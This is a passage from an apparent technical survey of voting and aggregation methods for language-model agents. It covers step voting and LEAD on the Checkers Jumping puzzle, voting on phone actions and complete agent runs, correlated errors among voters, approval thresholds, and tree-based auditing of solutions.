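Step voting got through more than a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi but failed at fewer than 200 moves of Checkers Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé report this in *LEAD* (2026), named after their proposed remedy, Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition. Checkers Jumping is played on a row of cells, with $n$ red checkers at the left end, $n$ blue ones at the right end and one empty cell between them. Red checkers move only right and blue ones only left. A checker can slide into the empty cell beside it, or jump into it over one checker of the other colour. The goal is to swap the positions of the two colours.

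The rules determine the length of the solution. Each of the $2n$ checkers has to travel $n+1$ cells, for a total of $2n(n+1)$ cells. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes $n^2$ jumps of two cells each. The checkers cover the remaining $2n$ cells by sliding one cell at a time, so the solution has $n^2 + 2n = (n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. That is 8 moves with two checkers of each colour and 195 with thirteen.

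No checker can move back, so one bad move can end the game. In the row R _ R B B, where the underscore is the empty cell, the first blue checker can jump over the red one beside it. The row becomes R B R _ B and the game goes on. If the first red checker slides right instead, the row becomes _ R R B B and nothing can move. Pushkin and Abbé's prompt lists three losing patterns (_ R R, B B _ and B _ R, unless their checkers have already reached their final places). The model has to find the possible moves, work out the row each would produce and choose a move that avoids these patterns. As in the MAKER run, the researchers supply the plan and test whether the model can carry it out.

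### From one long reply to single moves

The simplest method is to ask for the whole solution in one reply, but one mistake can lead to more. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that models made errors in tracking a state on 3.1% of reasoning steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of those that followed a wrong one. Part of this gap may reflect difficult stretches, where errors would cluster anyway.

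Pushkin and Abbé also used a method with repeated restarts and one that divides the work as finely as possible, with a single move per model call. They found that dividing the work was essential for stability. In the single-move version, which they call atomic decomposition, each call receives the current row and returns the next move and the new row. They ran this version both without voting and with MAKER's first-to-ahead-by-3 rule, but without MAKER's step of discarding suspect replies.

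### A few steps with most of the errors

At $n = 11$, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 14% of runs with isolated steps and no voting, and voting raised this only to 76%. If the model's errors were spread evenly over the 143 moves, it would get each move right about 98.6% of the time without voting, and a winning margin of three votes would raise the success rate to about 99.96%.

Pushkin and Abbé sampled 50 solutions for each step and found that the models made almost no errors on most steps but were wrong more than half the time on a few. Such steps appeared with o4-mini from $n = 12$ and with GPT-5.2 at $n = 15$.

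More votes make an error at such a step more likely. Suppose a model is wrong 60% of the time and always gives the same wrong row. A single call is right 40% of the time, a vote with a margin of three is right 23% of the time, and a vote with a margin of six is right only 8% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that the voters share circumstances in which each is right less than half the time. Here the shared circumstance is the step, and one such step can stop the whole run. At $n = 12$, voting succeeded in 16% of runs. One step with an error rate of about 63% would produce that success rate even if the other 167 steps were perfect.

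The models fail on the hard steps mainly by miscounting checkers, which has little to do with strategy. On two of o4-mini's worst steps at $n = 13$, a red checker should join a long block of red checkers, but the model usually leaves one out when it writes the new row. For example, when a ninth checker joins eight, it writes only eight, so the row is one cell too short. GPT-5.2 tends to make the opposite mistake, adding an extra blue checker to a long block of blue ones.

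Pushkin and Abbé tested choosing a move and carrying it out separately, with 32 votes per step. The model was about as accurate on the full step as on carrying out a given move, so writing the new row limited its accuracy. On the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini mostly erred by choosing the wrong move. Each disk there has its own number, which makes the new position easier to write down.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, found a related weakness in all 205 models they tested. They asked for the exact number of identical items in a sequence. Every model whose limit they could determine lost count at some length, with a median limit of 50 items and a maximum of 627. Turning on reasoning did not change the median. Because the items are identical, a model that writes down a subtotal partway through can't find the place in the sequence that it refers to. But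 a row with thirteen checkers of each colour has only 27 cells, well below the median limit. The counting problem probably contributes to the hard steps but can't explain them alone, and the model must also choose a move and rewrite the row.

Identical pieces may also hurt the vote by making different mistakes look the same. A model that drops the third red checker in a block writes the same row as one that drops the fifth. If the checkers were numbered, the wrong votes would be split between two answers. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) proves that merging wrong answers can never help a plurality vote, and, as with self-consistency, merging can turn a likely win into a likely loss.

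### Each model has its own hard steps

Pushkin and Abbé also compared where different models go wrong at $n = 13$. They used total variation distance, which is 0 if two models' errors fall on the steps in the same proportions and 1 if the two models never err on the same step. The distance between models was much larger than the variation within any one model, so which steps are hard depends largely on the model rather than the puzzle.

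Mixing models might therefore remove many of the hard steps. If one model is right 40% of the time on a step and two others are right 99% of the time, a voter drawn at random is right 79% of the time. With a margin of three, the vote would be right about 98% of the time, even in the worst case, where all the errors agree. Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining models but didn't test it. A mixture would also bring in the other models' hard steps, so it works only if most of the group is reliable on each hard step.

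### No recovery from a wrong state

After a wrong vote, the next agents start from the wrong row. They never see the earlier rows or the losing votes, so they can't go back to earlier work the way a model writing one long solution can when it notices a contradiction. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

A missing checker is an especially serious error because no legal move can put it back. In the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, a player can reverse a legal but wrong move, although the solution is then no longer the shortest. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that agents in other tasks with fixed rules also had trouble recovering from early choices that looked good at the time. Those agents chose badly because they judged one step at a time, whereas the error in Checkers Jumping is usually in recording the move rather than choosing it.

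### How LEAD decides a step

LEAD tries to prevent wrong commitments by asking about the same step from two different starting points:

1. A program draws $n$ isolated answers for the current step, so 13 answers at $n = 13$. If they all agree, it commits the result and goes on.
2. If any answer differs, the program drops these votes and starts a new count. It asks the model for the next eight moves from the current row, and separately for eight moves from the row before it. Each such sequence is called a rollout.
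3. The rollout from the earlier row begins with a move that the group has already made. If that move or the row it leads to differs from the committed one, the program discards the rollout and samples another.
4. Each rollout then gives one vote on the current step. The vote is the first move and row of the rollout that starts at the current row, and the second move and row of the one that starts earlier.
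5. The program keeps adding pairs of votes until one result leads every other by three.

Voting on a step in isolation asks the model the same question about the same row each time, so a row that causes a miscount will keep causing it. A rollout that starts one move earlier reaches the decision from a different row, which may not cause the same miscount.

At $n = 15$, GPT-5.2's accuracy on its hardest step, step 63, depended heavily on where the rollout started. Rollouts that started at that step got it right 50% of the time, compared with 74% for those that started one move earlier. Those that started two or three moves earlier got it right every time.

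The check in the third part of the procedure makes the earlier start more useful. The rollouts that started one move before step 63 were 74% accurate on their first move and 73% accurate on their eighth, which suggests that those with a correct first move almost always continued correctly. The check keeps only the rollouts with a correct first move, so nearly all of their votes on step 63 should be right. If the votes from the current row are right half the time, each new pair of votes either adds two to the right result's lead or leaves it unchanged, so the wrong result has almost no chance of winning.

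But this works only while the committed states are correct. Once a wrong row is accepted, the check discards every rollout that gets the earlier move right and keeps those that repeat the mistake. LEAD makes wrong commitments less common but cannot undo them.

### Results on three models

The success rates, in percent, were as follows. Qwen here is Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an open model.

| Model | $n$ | Moves | Isolated steps | Step voting | LEAD |
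|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen | 14 | 224 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen | 15 | 255 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen | 16 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

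With step voting, GPT-5.2 did very well at sizes 14 and 16 and badly at 13, 15 and 17. This pattern would be strange if length made the puzzle difficult. It makes more sense if success depends on whether a puzzle of a given size contains rows that the model miscounts, though it's unclear why the odd sizes would be worse.

LEAD's scores are all multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 runs per score. If so, o4-mini succeeded in five more runs at $n = 13$ than at $n = 12$, a difference that could be due to chance.

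Pushkin and Abbé write that LEAD consistently beats step voting, but with Qwen at $n = 14$ it scored 84% against step voting's 100%. This is probably because LEAD drops all the isolated votes as soon as one differs. Even a 13-to-1 split in favour of the right row leaves the decision to the rollouts, which may be less reliable on an easy step. For o4-mini, asking for eight moves slightly lowered accuracy on the average step but raised it on the hardest ones.

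A unanimous vote can also be wrong, which became a serious problem for GPT-5.2 at $n = 17$ and Qwen at $n = 16$. Pushkin and Abbé expected almost no successes there with the usual $n$ votes, so they collected 70 answers per step and drew 70 votes from that pool with replacement. If a model gives the same wrong row 95% of the time, 17 independent votes will all agree on it 42% of the time, compared with about 10% for the larger draw. LEAD's scores in these two rows of the table therefore depend on a change that Pushkin and Abbé made after seeing where the standard version would fail.

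### Which parts do the work

Pushkin and Abbé also removed one part of LEAD at a time. These are the success rates for three of the harder cases, with step voting for comparison:

| Version | o4-mini, $n = 12$ | o4-mini, $n = 13$ | GPT-5.2, $n = 15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LEAD | 56 | 76 | 100 |
| Rollouts no longer than needed | 32 | 28 | 32 |
| No check against committed moves | 64 | 52 | 80 |
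| Rollouts from the current row only | 4 | 0 | 60 |
| Step voting | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The earlier starting point matters most. Without it, LEAD still beat step voting with o4-mini at $n = 11$, by 96% to 76%, but did no better at $n = 12$ and $n = 13$. With GPT-5.2 at $n = 15$, LEAD without the earlier starting point still helped a good deal. The effect of the check against committed moves is less certain, since removing it raised one score by 8 points, or two runs out of 25.

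The effect of the rollouts' length is harder to explain. Asking for eight moves instead of the one or two LEAD needs raised o4-mini's success at $n = 13$ from 28% to 76%, even though LEAD takes only one move from each rollout for the vote and discards the later ones. It never judges a move by what follows from it, which is what lookahead usually means and how *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* uses the term. Perhaps a model that has to write a longer sequence works out its first moves differently.

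For GPT-5.2, starting rollouts even earlier could replace making them longer. Adding rollouts from two moves back raised the short version's score at $n = 15$ from 32% to 100%. This fits the measurements on step 63, where rollouts from two moves back were always right. With full-length rollouts, adding this starting point did not significantly improve the score.

### The cost of checking every step

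With o4-mini, LEAD used 3.8 million tokens per solution at $n = 11$, 5.6 million at $n = 12$ and 7.0 million at $n = 13$, about four to five times as many as step voting, which used between 1.0 and 1.5 million.

Rollouts use few of LEAD's 7.0 million tokens at $n = 13$. One isolated call per step uses 460,000 tokens over the whole puzzle, and LEAD makes 13 such calls at each step to test for unanimity before determining whether rollouts are needed. These calls use about 6.0 million tokens. By the same calculation, the unanimity test uses 92% of the tokens at $n = 11$ and 82% at $n = 12$. Stopping at the first disagreement could save some tokens, but most steps have no disagreement, and using fewer votes would let more wrong results pass unanimously.

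Whether LEAD is worth using depends on the size of the puzzle. A finished solution is easy to check, so one could repeat step voting until it succeeds. At $n = 12$, this would take about 7.9 million tokens per correct solution, compared with 10 million for LEAD. At $n = 13$, step voting never succeeded, and repeating it would probably be useless.

### Easier fixes for the same errors

Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding suspect replies, as MAKER does, would catch errors that a model makes consistently. On the Towers of Hanoi, the wrong results at step 10,241 did pass MAKER's format check, which required every disk to appear exactly once. But a similar check for Checkers Jumping would require $n$ red checkers, $n$ blue ones and one empty cell. It would reject any row with a missing or extra checker, which is the main error on the hard steps that Pushkin and Abbé print.

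Suppose 60% of the replies to a step have the wrong number of checkers, 39% are right and 1% are wrong in some other way. If a check removes the replies with the wrong number, 39 of every 40 that remain are right, and an ordinary step vote would almost always succeed. *From Discovery to Decision* proves that if the right answer already has a plurality, removing replies that fail a condition every right answer must meet can't make it lose. The program would need more calls, but mainly on the few hard steps. Without such a check, the comparison is a fair test of the voting rule but a poor one of MAKER as a whole.

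The program could also update the row itself and let the agents vote only on the move. This would remove the task that limits o4-mini here, but the program would need to know the rules. Pushkin and Abbé suggest the smaller change of numbering the checkers or the cells so that the model no longer has to copy long blocks of identical symbols, but they left this for later work. In Dai and Fan's experiments, changing the notation shifted a model's counting limit severalfold. One model counted the letter *a* correctly up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs did.

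If new labels removed the hard steps, plain step voting might solve much longer versions of the puzzle, and LEAD would have little to correct. The broader case for LEAD therefore depends on tasks where the hard steps have a cause that is harder to fix than notation. Results on Checkers Jumping can't show how common such tasks are, because the prompt includes the strategy.

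## Step voting outside puzzles

In both puzzles, agents had to write down the new position after every move, and on Checkers Jumping, writing it down caused most of the errors on the hard steps. A phone or code repository keeps track of the state itself. When an agent taps a button, the phone shows the next screen, and all the voters can start from there. But the steps differ from one another much more than puzzle moves do, and often more than one next action is right.

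### Voting on taps and typed text

*AppCopilot* (Fan, Dang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that operates a phone by looking at its screen. At each step, several agents see the same screen, and each proposes an action, such as tapping a point, pressing a key or typing some text. A program picks the most common type of action. If that type is a key press or typed text, the program uses the most common value. If it is a tap, the program averages the proposed coordinates and uses the proposal closest to the average.

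Both stages can override an agreement among agents. Suppose two of five agents propose typing the same name into a search box, while the other three propose tapping three different buttons. Tapping wins three to two, and the phone receives a tap that only one agent proposed. Or suppose all five propose tapping in the same column, three of them on a button 100 pixels from the top, one at 300 pixels and one at 900. The average is 300, so the single tap at 300 beats the three that agree. Counting votes for each button would avoid this. AppCopilot could do so because it already uses a separate model to locate the buttons on the screen, and it moves any tap that misses them all to the centre of the nearest one.

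The details of an action matter because models get the type of action right more often than the whole action. On a test with Chinese apps, GPT-5 chose the right type 70.6% of the time and the exact action 33.0% of the time. AgentCPM-GUI, the specialised model that AppCopilot builds on, scored 96.9% and 91.3%.

Scores of this kind can be too strict, since a task may have several good routes. When Fan and colleagues asked for the highest-rated restaurant nearby, AppCopilot succeeded once by following a recommendation on an app's home page and once by searching for restaurants and sorting them by rating. Agents voting on a step can therefore split their votes among correct actions. If two of seven agents tap the recommendation, two tap the search box and three tap an advertisement, the advertisement gets the most votes.

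Fan and colleagues write that their voting scheme significantly improves task success, but they report no comparison with the vote switched off. AppCopilot as a whole predicted recorded actions about as well as AgentCPM-GUI, so if the vote was on in that test, it can't have added much. The other evidence is demonstrations on individual tasks, such as buying phone credit. In that task, the system stops at the payment screen and waits for the user to confirm, which is sensible because no later vote can undo a payment.

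### Voting over complete runs

The alternative is to vote on the final answers of complete runs. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, ran five models up to four times on the same tasks. On web searches, average accuracy rose from 19.1% with one run to 25.1% with a vote over four. On questions that require calculations with facts scattered through long documents, it rose from 38.0% to 50.1%. At least one of the four runs was right on 29.7% of the searches and 58.7% of the calculations, so the vote still missed some correct answers that the models had found.

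The reported gain on coding tasks is also large, from 16.8% to 26.3%, but it looks too large for a plain vote. Two votes can only agree or tie, so if ties are broken at random, a vote over two runs should on average match the average accuracy of the two runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 23.8% of the coding tasks in one run, and at least one of two runs solved 31.5%. The second run can't have solved more than 31.5%, so a vote over the two should reach at most 27.7%, but the reported figure is 31.5%. All five models exceed this limit on coding, and a few of the other scores do too. The scoring therefore seems to use some information besides the votes, and the gains on searches and calculations may also be too high.

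Li and colleagues tried up to 16 runs per task with two of the models on coding and tool-use tasks. The share of tasks with at least one right run kept rising, but the gains from voting shrank after four runs. They also tried using the extra computation for one longer run, which did not help reliably. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 26.6% of the searches right when it worked until it had used 80,000 tokens of context, and 23.2% when it had to continue to 128,000.

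Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, compared several ways of combining eight runs of a search agent. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and BrowseComp-Plus asks the same kind of question about a fixed collection of documents. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of expert questions from many fields. Averaged over three models, accuracy in percent was:

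| Benchmark | One run | Plain vote | Vote weighted by confidence | Most confident run | Agent that reads the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 39.3 | 46.9 | 59.1 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 57.3 | 64.9 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 74.4 |
| HLE | 36.7 | 41.3 | 43.4 | 47.5 | 50.5 |

The plain vote gained 5 to 8 points over one run. Weighting the votes by each agent's reported confidence added up to 12 more points, although confidence weights made almost no difference to self-consistency on mathematics. A likely reason is that an agent can often tell when its search has found no evidence, which gives it good reason to report low confidence, but it may not notice a mistake in algebra.

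In the last column's method, another agent reviews the eight answers instead of counting votes. It searches the records of the runs by keyword and reads the parts it needs, so it can check an answer against the pages the answer is based on. This added only 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs, so the table compares ways of combining runs reasonably fairly, but each of them costs about eight times as much as the single run in the first column.

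### Reports and changed files

Many agents produce long outputs, such as research reports. Two good reports on the same question will almost never match word for word, so each would get one vote. Lee and colleagues did not use voting for reports or for questions that ask for a list of answers. Their reading agent can still combine such runs. It raised the average score from 39.3 to 46.7 on ResearchRubrics, which scores research reports against a list of criteria.

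When the answer is a list, voting on each item seems workable and, like step voting, applies the vote to smaller parts of the answer. Suppose the right answer is (A, B, C), and three runs return (A, B), (B, C) and (A, C). No two lists match, but each item appears in two of them, so voting on each item returns the complete list, which none of the runs found.

Voting on each part separately is riskier with changed files, because the parts depend on one another. Suppose two runs give a function the same new name but rewrite the line that calls it differently, while a third run leaves both lines alone. In a line-by-line vote, the new name wins two to one, but the three versions of the call get one vote each. If the tie goes to the old version, the program calls a function that no longer exists. A safer method is to vote on whole sets of changes, grouping those that behave alike when run, as with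 the short Python programs. This requires inputs or tests that reveal differences in behavior.

### Voting on how to divide the task

Meyerson and colleagues chose the steps themselves when they tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi. In a preliminary test on large multiplications, they let the agents choose the steps. These agents all ran on gpt-4.1-mini.

An agent first proposes how to split a problem into two simpler ones and how to combine their answers. For 48,213 × 57,906, the two parts could be 48,213 × 57,000 and 48,213 × 906, with their results added. The program collects $2k-1$ such proposals, and other agents vote on them until one proposal has $k$ votes. If none reaches $k$, the one with the most votes wins. The parts can then be split again, to a depth of five. Agents also vote on the answers to the smallest problems and on each combined result.

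These voters choose among written proposals, so two agents can support the same idea without wording it identically. This avoids the exact matching that MAKER needed on the puzzle, but the quality of the vote is limited by how well the agents recognise a sound plan.

With a larger $k$, the system solved more of the problems, eventually reaching all the products of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those of two six-digit numbers. The depth stayed the same, so the improvement came from the voting. But raising $k$ strengthened all the votes at once, so it is impossible to tell how much the votes on dividing the problem contributed.

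The test compares the system with a single agent, not with self-consistency using the same amount of compute. Self-consistency would be a harder baseline to beat, because wrong products of ten or more digits probably seldom match, which favours a final-answer vote.

Multiplication is still a well-structured task. Meyerson and colleagues write that a more general system would have to handle an unknown number of steps, and steps that vary in kind and difficulty.

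### Looking for decisive steps

Extra votes on a step help most when that step can determine the outcome of the whole run. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for such steps by replaying parts of a coding agent's runs. The agent read a description of a software bug and had to find the files that needed changing. Its score, $Y$, was the share of those files it named.

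The researchers restarted a run after a chosen step and let the agent finish it eight times. The average score estimates

$$v_t = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{first } t \text{ steps}],$$

and the contribution of step $t$ is the change it makes, $\Delta_t = v_t - v_{t-1}$. If the agent finds half of the files on average when it continues from step 4, and 90% when it continues from step 5, then step 5 contributed 40 percentage points. In practice, the researchers sampled about five points per run, so most of their estimates cover a stretch of several steps.

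They estimated 190 effects in 38 runs. About 5% were statistically significant on their own, as expected by chance, and none were after correction for the number of tests. How much the scores varied between replays depended mainly on the task. After adjustment for the average score, the task explained 64% of the differences in this variation, compared with 20% expected by chance. The position of the step and the type of tool the agent used explained almost none.

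This is evidence that most coding runs, unlike Checkers Jumping, are not decided by a few identifiable steps. It suggests repeating whole runs on tasks with uncertain outcomes instead of looking for the right steps to vote on. But He and colleagues did not test any voting scheme, and eight replays can detect only very large effects. If a run succeeds about half the time, the success rates of two sets of eight replays have to differ by roughly 50 percentage points to be significant, even before the correction. Many smaller effects could together make a run fail without showing up in this test. The researchers treat the result as a limit on what they could measure at a feasible cost.

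Wrong steps are also easy to recover from in this task, since an agent that opens the wrong file can open another. Individual steps might affect the outcome more in tasks that involve editing code or sending messages.

The replays also showed that the agent's choices varied at some points and hardly at all at others. Where the model keeps proposing the same action, a vote among its samples will be unanimous and can't correct a wrong action.

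Asking a language model to pick out the decisive step is not a reliable shortcut. In a study by He and colleagues, a model judged which step was to blame in 70 runs, with and without seeing the steps that followed the one under review. In 59 runs, it chose a later step when it could see what followed than when it couldn't, and the average shift was more than half the length of the run. Its choice therefore depended heavily on information that a program wouldn't yet have when deciding where to add votes during a run.

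## When the voters share a mistake

Voting works best when agents make mistakes independently. But agents may read the same wrong web page or start from the same false premise, and then most of them fail together. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, models this with nine agents that vote yes or no. In 90% of cases, each agent is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In the other 10%, a shared failure makes each agent wrong 80% of the time.

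The majority is wrong in 1.96% of ordinary cases and 98.04% of shared failures, so its overall error rate is

$$0.9 \times 1.96\% + 0.1 \times 98.04\% = 11.57\%.$$

More voters push the first of these error rates towards zero and the second towards 100%. The overall error therefore stops falling at 10%, which is how often shared failures occur. Averaged over both states, one agent is wrong 26% of the time. The table compares the group with fully independent voters that have the same average error rate:

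| Voters | Majority error, independent voters | Majority error, shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| 3 | 16.8% | 18.3% |
| 9 | 5.7% | 11.6% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| 101 | under 0.001% | 10.0% |

With three voters the two groups look almost alike, so a small trial could easily miss the problem.

Voters can fail together on a single step as well as on a whole problem. If each of 100 steps has a one-in-1,000 chance of a shared failure that makes the majority wrong, step-level voting gets the whole chain right only about 90% of the time, even with unlimited voters. In the extreme case, a step is so hard that the group fails together on every attempt. If the mistake is in a document that all agents rely on throughout, voting at every step has no advantage over voting at the end.

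### When unanimity is a bad sign

In Krishnamaneni's model, how far a wide majority can be trusted depends on how often each agent errs during a shared failure. The next table gives the chance that the majority is wrong for each split of the nine votes, with individual error rates of 80% and 90% during such a failure.

| Split | Majority wrong, 80% error in failures | Majority wrong, 90% error in failures |
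|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

A unanimous verdict is barely more reliable than a 6–3 one in the first case, and less reliable than a 5–4 one in the second. All nine agents are wrong in 39% of these severe failures, while all nine are right in only 13% of ordinary cases, so unanimity is partly a sign of failure.

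This affects which verdicts are most worth checking. Suppose a verifier that errs 2% of the time can check about a quarter of the cases. With the milder failures, checking the 5–4 and 6–3 splits lowers the overall error from 11.6% to 7.9%, while checking cases at random lowers it only to 9.1%. With the severe failures, checking close splits gives an error of 10.0%, which is worse than the 9.4% from random checks. Checking unanimous verdicts first works best in that case, with an error of 6.7%.

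Krishnamaneni calculated these figures from assumed error rates and didn't measure them on real agents. To apply them, a designer would need cases with known answers to measure how often a choice that wins by a wide margin is wrong.

### Majorities of majorities

Large groups of agents sometimes report through team leads. In one arrangement in the model, each of three leads collects three votes and passes on only the majority verdict. If the teams cast two, two and zero votes for yes, two leads report yes and the final decision is yes, although only four of the nine agents voted for it.

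Taking the majority within each of three groups of three, then the majority of the groups, gives a different winner from a single nine-way vote in 54 of the 512 possible combinations of votes, always when the overall split is 5–4. With shared failures, grouping raises the error rate from 11.57% to 12.42%. Without them, it raises the rate from 1.96% to 3.02%, a much larger relative increase. Discarding the margins within groups also matters more as levels are added. With three levels of three, 8 of 27 votes can be enough to win.

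If each lead reports its number of yes votes instead, the three numbers add up to the full count, so the result is the same as counting all nine votes directly. The top agent still receives three messages instead of nine, though each message needs two bits instead of one. When there are more than two possible answers, each lead has to report a count for every answer its team gave, because an answer that comes second in every team may have the most votes overall.

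### How often real models err together

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* measures shared errors in 174,384 votes by 28 language models. The models had to approve or reject an item with a single word. There were four tasks:

- 400 claims, each with a piece of evidence that supports or refutes it
- 400 solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, half of them with a planted arithmetic error
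- 357 short programs, 157 of them altered so that they fail a test
- 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions

Each model judged every item four times, once at temperature 0 and three times at 0.7. The judgments were yes-or-no, like those step verifiers make, so the results are also relevant to votes among verifiers.

The study treats each vote as the result of a hidden score. Part of the score is common to all voters on that item, and the rest belongs to the individual voter. The correlation $\rho$ is the common part's share of the variation, from 0 for independent voters to almost 1 for voters that always agree. If each voter is right with probability $p$, above one half, the majority's error rate approaches

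$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

as the group grows, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters that are right 80% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, the limit is 13.9%. Unlimited voters would therefore remove less than a third of a single voter's 20% error.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Between open models from different families, the correlation averaged 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that deserved rejection. The difference was larger for some pairs. In fact-checking and on the misconceptions, some strongly correlated pairs were more correlated on bad items than on good ones. If the same is true of a whole committee, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than approval by eight of nine, much as in the model above.

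Using a different model helped more than asking the same one again. Repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of about 1, and taking the majority of three hardly reduced errors. But choosing models from different families gave no clear extra benefit. On bad items, pairs from the same family had a lower average correlation than pairs from different families, 0.48 compared with 0.60. The two groups of pairs also differed in skill and in the tasks on which their correlation could be measured, and after adjusting for both, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

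The one-word format probably exaggerates how much repeated samples agree, since a model that doesn't reason has few ways to vary. When five models reasoned before judging the claims, the correlation between repeated samples fell to about 0.80. Reasoning also lowered the correlation between different open models, clearly on claims and misconceptions and less clearly on the other tasks. Too few pairs of the strongest models were measurable to tell whether reasoning had the same effect on them. The method can't estimate a correlation when a model approves or rejects nearly everything, so it is least informative about models that are almost always right.

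Larger committees still helped on most tasks. Expanding the committee from three models to 25 reduced a combined measure of wrong approvals and wrong rejections by 11% to 21% on three tasks. On mathematics, where many small models were close to guessing, it raised the measure by 3%.

### How many approvals to require

A committee that approves or rejects doesn't have to use a simple majority. It could require approval from seven of nine members if a wrong approval would be costly, or from only two if missing a good item would be worse. The study scores each threshold by its loss,

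$$R = \Pr(\text{reject} \mid \text{good}) + \kappa \Pr(\text{approve} \mid \text{bad}),$$

where $\kappa$ is larger when bad items are more common or wrong approvals more costly. A higher $\kappa$ never lowers the best threshold.

A strict threshold offers less protection when voters' errors are correlated. Suppose five voters each wrongly approve 25% of bad items. If they err independently, a unanimity rule lets through 0.1% of bad items. With a correlation of 0.6, it lets through about 5.4%.

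The researchers chose thresholds using half of the items and tested them on the other half, with $\kappa$ between 0.25 and 4. The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 for a simple majority. Choosing the threshold by cost while assuming independent errors lowered it to 52.50, and accounting for the measured correlations lowered it to 50.77. Most of the gain came from adjusting the threshold to the costs, which requires no estimate of correlation between voters. Accounting for the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but usually made little difference to the loss.

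Thresholds also can't make up for a lack of variety. They reduced the loss by about 20% in committees that included different models, but by only 2% in committees of repeated samples from one model.

### Auditing the points where solutions part

If agents share a mistake, vote counts are a poor guide to an answer's quality, but the solutions themselves may show which answer is sound. Some methods therefore collect complete solutions, as in final-answer voting, and compare their steps afterwards without committing the group to any step.

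*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentAuditor, which merges the agents' solutions into a tree. A program splits each solution into steps and adds them to the tree one by one. If a step is similar enough to one that already follows the same point, the program merges the two. Otherwise it starts a new branch. At each fork, a language model called the auditor sees the steps before the split and the next few steps on each branch. It picks a branch to follow by checking the arithmetic, logic and assumptions, so it can choose a branch with one supporter over a branch with two.

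In one example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight, so they need three of each. One agent added the two kinds of slices together before working out the number of pizzas, and another counted seven people instead of six. The auditor rejected both branches and kept the correct solution, which only one of the three agents had found.

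Yang and colleagues tested the auditor separately on problems where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right. It picked the right answer on 65% of these problems in GSM8K and 82% in the AMC, an American mathematics competition. The AMC score is very uncertain, since it would fit nine correct answers out of only eleven problems. When the majority was right, the auditor kept the right answer on 97% of GSM8K problems and 92% of AMC problems, but replaced it with a wrong one on the rest.

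An auditor that overturns even a small share of correct votes can cancel much of its gain. Suppose the majority is right on 840 of 1,000 problems and a minority is right on another 80. At the GSM8K rates, the auditor would correct 52 wrong votes and overturn 23 right ones, a net gain of about three percentage points. The measured gain was similar, averaging 3.2 points across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks. With the stronger Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the gain was only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

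Part of the gain comes from training the auditor to prefer branches that lead to right answers, however many agents support them. In a separate test, three agents answered factual questions independently:

| Method | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.8% | 59.9% |
| Judge that reads whole solutions | 30.5% | 58.5% |
| AgentAuditor, untrained | 32.3% | 60.9% |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 34.2% | 63.4% |

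The untrained auditor beat the ordinary judge by about two points on each set, which suggests that comparing solutions at the forks helps. Training added about two more points.

The auditor could not have corrected most of the vote's errors, because it can only choose among the answers it receives. No agent had the right answer on 83.1% of the questions that the vote got wrong in MuSiQue, and 76.2% in TriviaQA. The auditor also had nothing to decide when all three agents agreed. This happened on 40% of MuSiQue questions, and the shared answer was right on only 38% of those. The agents therefore agreed on a wrong answer for about a quarter of all MuSiQue questions, although exact matching may have marked some acceptable answers as wrong.

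The auditor was also often wrong when it overrode the vote. Only 25.8% of its overrides were correct on MuSiQue and 38.8% on TriviaQA. Accuracy still rose because many overrides only replaced one wrong answer with another. Out of every 100 MuSiQue questions, the auditor overrode the vote on about 30, correcting eight wrong answers and changing three right answers to wrong ones.

### Counting the steps behind an answer

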